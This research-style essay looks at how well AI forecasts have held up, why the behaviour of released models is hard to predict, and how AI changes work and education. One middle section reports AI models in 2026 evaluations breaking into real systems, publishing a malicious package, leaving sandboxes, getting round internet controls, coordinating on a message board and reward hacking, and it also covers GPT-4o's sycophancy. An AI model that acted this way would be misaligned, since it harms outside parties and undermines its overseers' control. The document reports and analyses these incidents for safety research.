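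Results like these had changed the panel's long-term views only slightly. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that compares it with past technologies, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The forecast that missed by the most years was in mathematics. In December 2024, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054, and that AI appears to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. LEAP's experts came closer a year after the survey. Their median forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was a 60% chance that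 AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

Neither survey makes it easy to tell whose long-term forecasts deserve trust. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later.

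### Forecasters who graded themselves

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast was much too conservative. She guessed that the true figure by December would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

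METR's November estimate was up to 27 hours, close to the January forecast that Cotra had given up on. However, METR had by then switched to harder tasks, and Cotra's revised guess was for tasks like the old ones. Because the tasks changed during the year, the January forecast may turn out to be accurate about METR's published number and still too low about what models can do.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions about things AI would not do that year. By August at least one had failed, because Claude models had finished two Pokémon games without special training. The prediction came with 80% confidence, and one in five predictions at that confidence level should fail.

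Todd's 2025 forecasts mostly underestimated progress. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 40% a year earlier. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Of the five panel forecasts he reviews, three were within his intervals or on course to be, and the other two were too low. His time-horizon forecast of six hours at 80% success was better, and seemed on track in October.

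Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress later takes it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

Todd found that leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have worked well. Under the stricter grading in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of five settled public forecasts came true on time, the one about an olympiad gold medal. The misses include predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents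 would join the workforce that year.

The two verdicts differ mainly in how they treat lateness. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss in the ledger, but Todd treats it as nearly right. Todd's rule is more useful to a reader who wants to know where AI is heading, but a company that hires or fires staff based on the predicted date needs the ledger's rule. Five forecasts are also too few to draw much of a conclusion about company leaders as a group, and these five were chosen because they were highly publicized.

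Hit rates are also impossible to judge without a probability for each prediction. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be impressive if the predictions were long shots but poor if they were near certainties.

### AI 2027 at successive dates

A scenario is harder to grade than a survey answer because its author links many events in one story. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fictional American company that automates its own research and builds superintelligence during 2027. They later explained that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were later. The most likely year can have only a 20% chance, with most of the remaining probability spread over later years.

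The writers measure the scenario's accuracy by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. If a change that takes six months in the scenario takes eight in reality, the real pace is 75% of the scenario's.

| Date of grading | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | The writers | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| August 2026 | The writers | 70% to 90% |
| November 2026 | The writers, using METR's assessment of Anthropic | AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the story |
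| December 2026 | An independent tracker of 66 testable claims | About 70% until a few weeks earlier |

The first grade of AI 2027's predictions depends on how the individual results are combined. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) scored 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. Averaging by category gives roughly 65%, while the mean of the individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The project preferred the lowest figure so that computing power would not dominate. The result for time horizons alone depends on the baseline. Progress was at 104% of the pace in the project's model but 66% of the pace on a graph it had published, which contained an error.

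The most disputed item, how much AI speeds up programming at AI companies, scored only 17%. In a discussion on the website Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers explained that the score was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025, so the 17% does not mean that progress had nearly stalled.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. In November the team concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the story. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that even the most aggressive version of the team's own forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. On this point, the story therefore looks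 more accurate than the model, which the same people built later and expected to be more reliable. The result depends on a single company and on METR's uncertain guess about how much of that company's acceleration AI had caused.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) records that three of the writers pushed back their dates for a superhuman programmer during 2025 and that two brought them forward again in early 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027. It had moved by about two years in less than eight months, so any one of these medians is best treated as provisional.

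MIT Technology Review also checked the scenario in December and, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), judged it largely correct on power use, data centre spending, and coding and hacking abilities. It found more misses outside the laboratory. The stock market was not up by 30%, and no protest against AI had drawn 10,000 people to Washington. The scenario's revenue forecast was also too low. Its leading company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

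### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes largely from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. He describes his method in an Asterisk interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He guessed what the next year would bring, then assumed that guess was right and guessed the year after. He did not expect every detail to come true, and he says the method worked better than he expected.

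*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the predictions for 2022 to 2024:

| Year | Predictions | Fully correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell each year, from 78% to 50% to 44%. This is expected when each year's predictions build on the last, because early mistakes carry over. The decline might also have other causes, since each year's predictions covered different things and one person graded them all. Even so, 19 of the 35 predictions were fully right, which is remarkable for a story about chatbots that Kokotajlo finished more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

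### Whether technical forecasts hold up better

Nardo argued in December 2026 that AI forecasters have predicted technology much more accurately than politics, the economy or culture. The 2021 scenario correctly predicted models that write notes to themselves, AI assistants and training runs that cost over $100 million. It wrongly predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

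Technical and social forecasts in the AI Digest survey can be compared by dividing the change that respondents predicted by the change that happened, so that a perfect forecast scores 100%. The median forecasts scored 94% on RE-Bench, 74% on OSWorld, 57% on Cybench and 127% on SWE-bench Verified, or 177% if the starting point for SWE-bench Verified is o3's score. Revenue scored 44%, and public concern scored between 660% and 890%, depending on the starting figure. Both social forecasts did worse than all but one of the benchmark forecasts on any reasonable reading, which supports Nardo. But there are only two social forecasts, and the actual change in public concern was so small that almost any error looks enormous.

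Older forecasts support the claim less clearly. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 questions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, and checked where each outcome fell in the range of the combined forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the range, half below the median, and so on. The outcomes roughly fit this pattern across all the questions. But forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out.

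The Metaculus forecasters' accuracy did not depend simply on whether a question was about technology, since computing power is as technical a subject as benchmark scores. Prieto warns that one measure of computing power covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so it may have little bearing on AI. The forecasts were also poor overall, only slightly better than spreading the probability evenly over every allowed answer. When they were too high, the outcome usually fell in the lowest tenth of the range.

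Some of the worst forecasts have been technical. Researchers who predicted a major mathematical discovery in the 2050s were off by almost three decades, on a question within their own field. Nardo's claim looks better when applied only to forecasters who take trend lines seriously, as he intended, but Todd was one of those forecasters and gave the mathematics result only a 7% chance.

Some social forecasts have also been correct. Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, although someone who assumed that nothing would change would have predicted the same. A forecaster has to beat such a simple rule to earn credit, and individuals in the 2022 tournament failed to do that. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* counts American controls on chip exports among the events that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario foresaw, although they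 came sooner than he had written.

The choice of questions also favours technical forecasts. A benchmark score cannot go above 100%, so if the current score is 72%, a forecaster who expects it not to fall can be at most 28 points too low, whereas revenue has no ceiling. Benchmarks also usually have past scores to extrapolate from, while a question about a protest or a merger of Chinese laboratories has no comparable data. Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data. If so, better records of how people use AI would narrow the gap, at least for quantities that change gradually.

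Nardo's main examples are two scenarios with the same lead writer. The surveys add more forecasters but few independent outcomes, because rapid progress in reasoning models affected every benchmark forecast for 2025. A fair test would have the same people answer technical and social questions covering the same period, with the questions chosen before anyone knew the answers, and would compare every forecast with a simple extrapolation. None of these surveys or scenarios meets all of those conditions.

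Forecasters underestimated both AI revenue and the use of AI at work, though there are few cases to judge from. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue by half, and superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, a figure the companies had passed by July. LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. These errors don't fit a popular view, which Epoch AI quotes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as sceptics expect. Public concern does fit that view, as does the lack of a productivity boom, which James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute pointed out to MIT Technology Review.

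A forecaster who lowered every social prediction would therefore have improved the ones about public opinion but made the ones about revenue worse. Forecasters can also overcorrect. After seeing revenue beat so many forecasts, Todd predicted revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, and in October he thought this might be his only forecast that was too high.

AI systems may soon produce many more forecasts to check. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It lists among the remaining challenges conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another, such as how a new law would affect employment. Conditional forecasts are also harder to grade, because if the law never passes, nobody finds out whether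 the forecast was right.

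## Why the behaviour of released models is hard to foresee

Most of the benchmark forecasts were about what a model can do when testers set it up well. A company that releases a model also needs to know what the model will do when millions of people use it for their own purposes. The two can differ a great deal. A model that can give a frank opinion may usually flatter the user instead, and a model that can break into computers may almost never try.

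### Abilities that nobody had asked about

Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 paper lists open-ended inputs as one of four features of large models and illustrates the problem with the computer game AI Dungeon. The game's makers had trained GPT-3 further to run fantasy role-playing adventures. Players discovered that the right inputs would get it to discuss any subject, so they could use the game to reach everything else GPT-3 could do.

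Ganguli and colleagues used records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, to compare how well language models and COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk, predict reoffending. They thought nobody should use language models for this, and chose the task because the harm would be obvious. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

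The largest model was also 1.5 times as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white defendants. When the descriptions mentioned race, this ratio rose to 2.21, above COMPAS's 1.92. Mentioning race made no significant difference to accuracy, so a tester who measured only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias. These models are long out of date, but testers can still look for faults only in uses they have thought of.

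### Faults too rare to show up in a test

Even when testers know what to look for, they may not ask often enough. If a fault occurs with probability p on each query, the chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault with a probability of one in a million, this gives:

| Queries | Expected number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
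| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

A test of 10,000 queries will probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million uses, but that fault will occur about a thousand times in a billion uses. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety. If 10,000 queries produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in 10,000, which could still mean up to about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. How much this matters depends on the fault. A thousand rude replies would be a minor nuisance, but a single usable set of instructions for a weapon could be a disaster.

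### Extrapolating from the most fault-prone queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more from a small test. A query that gets a safe reply once may get a harmful one on another attempt. The researchers call the chance of a harmful reply the query's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by repeating the query many times. For one particular harmful sentence, they can instead calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

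Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so these are the ones to extrapolate from. The researchers first convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then assume that among the highest scores, the share of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln(share) = aψ + b

They fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one query in n exceeds comes from setting the share to 1/n:

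ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Since a is negative, this score rises with n. Converting it back into a probability gives a power law,

−ln p(n) = K × n^(−k),

where K = e^(b/a) and k = −1/a. This has the same form as the scaling law for loss, with the number of queries in place of compute and no irreducible minimum.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance (the numbers are invented). The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the law predicts that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase:

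| Queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln p | 13.8 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Chance of a harmful reply to the worst query | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly get no harmful replies. But among a million queries of the same kind, the worst one is forecast to produce a harmful reply about once in 15 attempts.

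To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues took various dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each one. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of thousands on average.

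When the method was wrong, it mostly overestimated the risk. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An underestimate is more dangerous because it may lead a developer to release a model that needs more work.

A second experiment tested forecasts for ordinary use. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off, and varied the standing instructions that tell a model what kind of assistant to be. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Developers most need forecasts for questions where that probability stayed below 50% throughout the test, and on those the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. A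 model may also act differently when it has real tools than when it chooses between two written answers.

All these results depend on the test queries and the later ones coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the distributions differ. People who want harmful information change their questions when the first ones fail, and other users find new purposes for a model as it improves. The researchers also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses would take six. Finally, a behaviour has to be chosen before its probability can be measured, so the method can forecast frequency only for faults that are already known.

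### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A larger sample would have done little to prevent the best-known fault in a released model, because the fault was common. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

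OpenAI had tested the update with sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff also tried the model by hand, and a small share of users received it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions. The results on the question sets generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff who tried it said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released it.

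None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The A/B test could not make up for this because it relied on signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used as a reward in training the update. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, these ratings will push a model towards flattery in training and then make the flattery look like an improvement in the test. OpenAI also found that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination.

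OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of fault, since its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to flatter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on the subject. The company had also begun research on emotional reliance, but this had not yet led to a test that updates had to pass.

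OpenAI had not foreseen how much the use of ChatGPT would change. It wrote that people had come to rely on the model for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone checking a spreadsheet. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a change in what a small share of them wanted could affect millions of people even if the model stayed the same.

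### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

In 2026 some models did serious damage while they were still being tested. Several companies were running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The developers ran the models without many of the safeguards used in their public products, because they wanted to measure what the underlying models could do.

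Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

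In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that the environment was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. By September it had changed its mind and attributed them to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

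Replays also weakened the most reassuring result. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, and in July Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. But when researchers restarted the run from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped again only about 5% of the time, which shows that a single run gives little idea of what a model usually does.

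The company's tests before release had found milder forms of both faults. Claude Fable 5, for example, had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business. But testers had never tried a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its permitted limits and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how models got round the controls on their internet access, used an internal software service as a message board, helped one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many were looking for answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so the behaviour was concentrated on the tasks least likely to be solved honestly.

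An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. The underlying fault was also familiar. It was reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. A decade earlier, OpenAI had given the example of a boat-racing program that circled to collect targets instead of finishing the race.

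### How much the setting changes the rate

A third group of tests gives some idea of how much such behaviour depends on the setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. In Anthropic's own search, break-ins occurred in about one run in 23,500. Using that rate to predict the institute's results would have given an expected 0.002 such runs.

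The comparison is crude because the two sets of runs covered different models and tasks, and the institute counted more kinds of action. Even so, the gap is far larger than the errors in most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts, and it arose when the conditions changed.

Anthropic later built simulated scenarios to measure how often its models would behave this way. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise, and the share in which it tried to escape its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) during other technical work.

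| Model | Severely harmful action in hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did badly in both columns, but across all eight models the rank correlation between them is zero. Scores on capability benchmarks, by contrast, are correlated closely enough that a single index can predict a missing score. If bad behaviour in one setting is a poor predictor of bad behaviour in another, no such index will work for behaviour, and developers must test each setting separately.

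Eight models are too few to establish this, since a true correlation of 0.7 in either direction could produce the same result. Anthropic also warns against relying on the exact ranking, because an automated auditor created the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The situation in the hacking exercise was fake, and the models took severely harmful actions only when they had described it as fake in some way.

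### Predicting the kind of failure

Some people think these events should have surprised nobody. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues expected developers to discover safety problems only after release. In August 2025 *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan) predicted more harmful incidents as the use of AI agents spread. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, recalls exercises it ran that spring and summer about a loss of control at a leading AI company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had also documented 44 cases of agents that acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

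These warnings were right, which undermines any claim that such failures were unimaginable. But none of these sources named the model, the month or the chain of events, so their warnings were easier to get right than a dated forecast. A prediction that incidents will increase as agents spread comes true if almost anything goes wrong, and people remember the warnings that came true better than those that did not.

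A general warning is most useful when developers can turn it into a test. This was fairly simple for sycophancy, since OpenAI could have asked GPT-4o about bad ideas and counted how often it approved. The hacking incidents required a particular combination of an impossible task, an open connection and doubtful evidence about what was real. Testing 20 known faults across 50 kinds of task and ten unusual conditions would mean covering 10,000 combinations. Testing each combination 100 times would take a million runs, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours each. Even then, 100 runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3% for that combination.

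Extrapolating from one model to the next is also unreliable. After the incidents, Anthropic measured biased reasoning in its models on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Most older models averaged between 4.5 and 6, and Mythos Preview averaged 2.4. A forecaster would have expected its successor, Mythos 5, to do at least as well, but it averaged about 4. The next models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, scored below 2.

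Anthropic has not traced the setback to a single cause, but it thinks one of its decisions contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without these exercises much more pleasant to use. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it for release.

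## From capability to economic and social effects

Even a model that always behaved as its developers intended would affect the economy only once people used it and changed what they did as a result. A forecaster who knows exactly what the model can do still has to predict what firms, schools, hospitals and governments will do with it.

### The steps after a capability exists

Suppose a model can read an insurance claim and judge correctly whether the policy covers it. A software company has to turn this ability into a product that works with insurers' records, and insurers have to buy it. Claims handlers then have to stop reading every document themselves, or the insurer saves no time. Rival insurers may buy the same product and cut their prices, and a regulator may insist that a person approve every refusal. The effect on the whole economy depends on what everyone does with the time and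 money saved.

| Step | What can block it | What can amplify it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Rare mistakes cost more than the product earns | One model can run thousands of products |
| Adoption | Old computer systems, privacy rules, distrust | Users need only a phone or a web browser |
| Change in how work is done | People ignore the tool, or spend the saved time checking it | A firm redesigns jobs around the tool |
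| Response of competitors and governments | A regulator restricts the use | Rivals have to adopt the tool to keep up |
| Aggregate result | A slow step elsewhere holds up the extra output | Lower prices attract new customers, or AI speeds up research |

These steps can change the direction of an effect as well as its size. If AI halves the labour needed to translate a page and customers order three times as many pages, employment in translation rises by half. If they order only 50% more, it falls by a quarter. The model's scores on translation tests would be the same in both cases.

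### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested most of this path for one narrow use. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the trial, software rated each image for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared the two procedures in about 106,000 women, who were randomly assigned to one or the other. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

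| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years after screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Interim results had also shown that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

It is less certain that the higher detection rate improves health. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later, and that reduction could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to do harm, and two years is too short to show whether more women survive. However, the trial's main purpose was to check that AI did not lead to more missed cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening*, the investigators concluded that it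 did not and that clinics could consider using it. AI also saves radiologists time, which is valuable even if it finds no additional dangerous cancers.

A Swedish hospital can use this result to predict its own results with some confidence, because the researchers tested the software together with radiologists in a working screening programme and counted cancers instead of correct answers on a benchmark. The prediction would be weaker for a country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, because the software would save less labour there.

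### AI tutors in schools and universities

An AI tutor's effect depends on how students use it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. But the study assigned participants to tutoring, whereas a student in an ordinary class can choose not to use the tutor.

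Three other trials reported in 2026 gave very different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the largest gain, from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini in about half their lessons, with two pupils to a device and a teacher in charge. The AI classes gained 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

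The researchers were surprised that 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours of use they had asked for, because voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5%. Stronger pupils gained most. The trial's figures imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, and only 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. The overall estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

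*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found a much smaller effect in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Over two years, pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what one would expect from Khan Academy without AI, based on other research. Almost every pupil tried the tutor, but the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Khan Academy has since changed the tutor so that it starts automatically.

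A small gain can still be worthwhile if it is cheap. The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per pupil a year. Human tutoring typically adds about 0.3 standard deviations, but intensive tutoring programmes often cost several thousand dollars.

Access to an AI tutor lowered students' grades in a trial at a large American university. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students, to have the tutor built into their course website or not. Among classes taking the same course, the tutor reduced final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, equivalent to a fall from the 50th percentile to the 36th, and recorded participation in online activities by 0.90 standard deviations. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions,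 and only 11% were for practice or test preparation. Across all the courses in the trial, grades fell by a smaller 0.29 standard deviations, and the evidence for this effect was weaker.

In November, a larger trial, with 7,200 students, found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes, such as exam practice and role-play with simulated managers. Scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations in exams taken without AI.

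Li and colleagues credit the gain to instructors' knowledge of their own students. This is plausible, but it does not fully explain the contradiction, because instructors in the other university trial also chose the tutor's materials and could switch it between giving answers and coaching. The trials also measured different outcomes. Final grades can include marks for homework and participation, so a student who asks the tutor a question instead of posting it in the class discussion might lose marks without learning less. The courses, the underlying models and the instructors' enthusiasm may also have mattered. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, notes that teachers' choices about AI are closely connected to their courses and institutions, which makes it hard to generalise from those choices.

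A school choosing a tutor therefore cannot use the model's scores to predict even whether the tutor will help or harm pupils. It would do better to ask how pupils will spend their time. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around the tutor, while in Tennessee, pupils decided whether to ask for help.

### METR's trials with programmers

Programming might be an easier case, since models are good at it and programmers can judge the results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers working on 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the study randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task.

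Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, yet afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Surveys in which workers estimate their own time savings may therefore be unreliable. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the result applies to developers who knew their code extremely well and used models from early 2025.

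METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time taken to complete tasks by 18% for the ten developers from the first trial (interval: 38% reduction to 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (interval: 15% reduction to 9% increase). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had kept tasks out of the trial that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

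In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 90% of the time on three of them and 5% on the other seven. The average saving is 30.5%, but if the developer submits only the seven, the trial would measure 5%. The actual bias in METR's trial was probably smaller, since most developers and tasks were unaffected.

Some developers refused to take part, though METR was paying $50 an hour for work they chose themselves. The cut from $150 in the first trial probably put some people off, but interviews suggested that developers refused mainly because they now expected more from AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this type of trial no longer measures the effect reliably.

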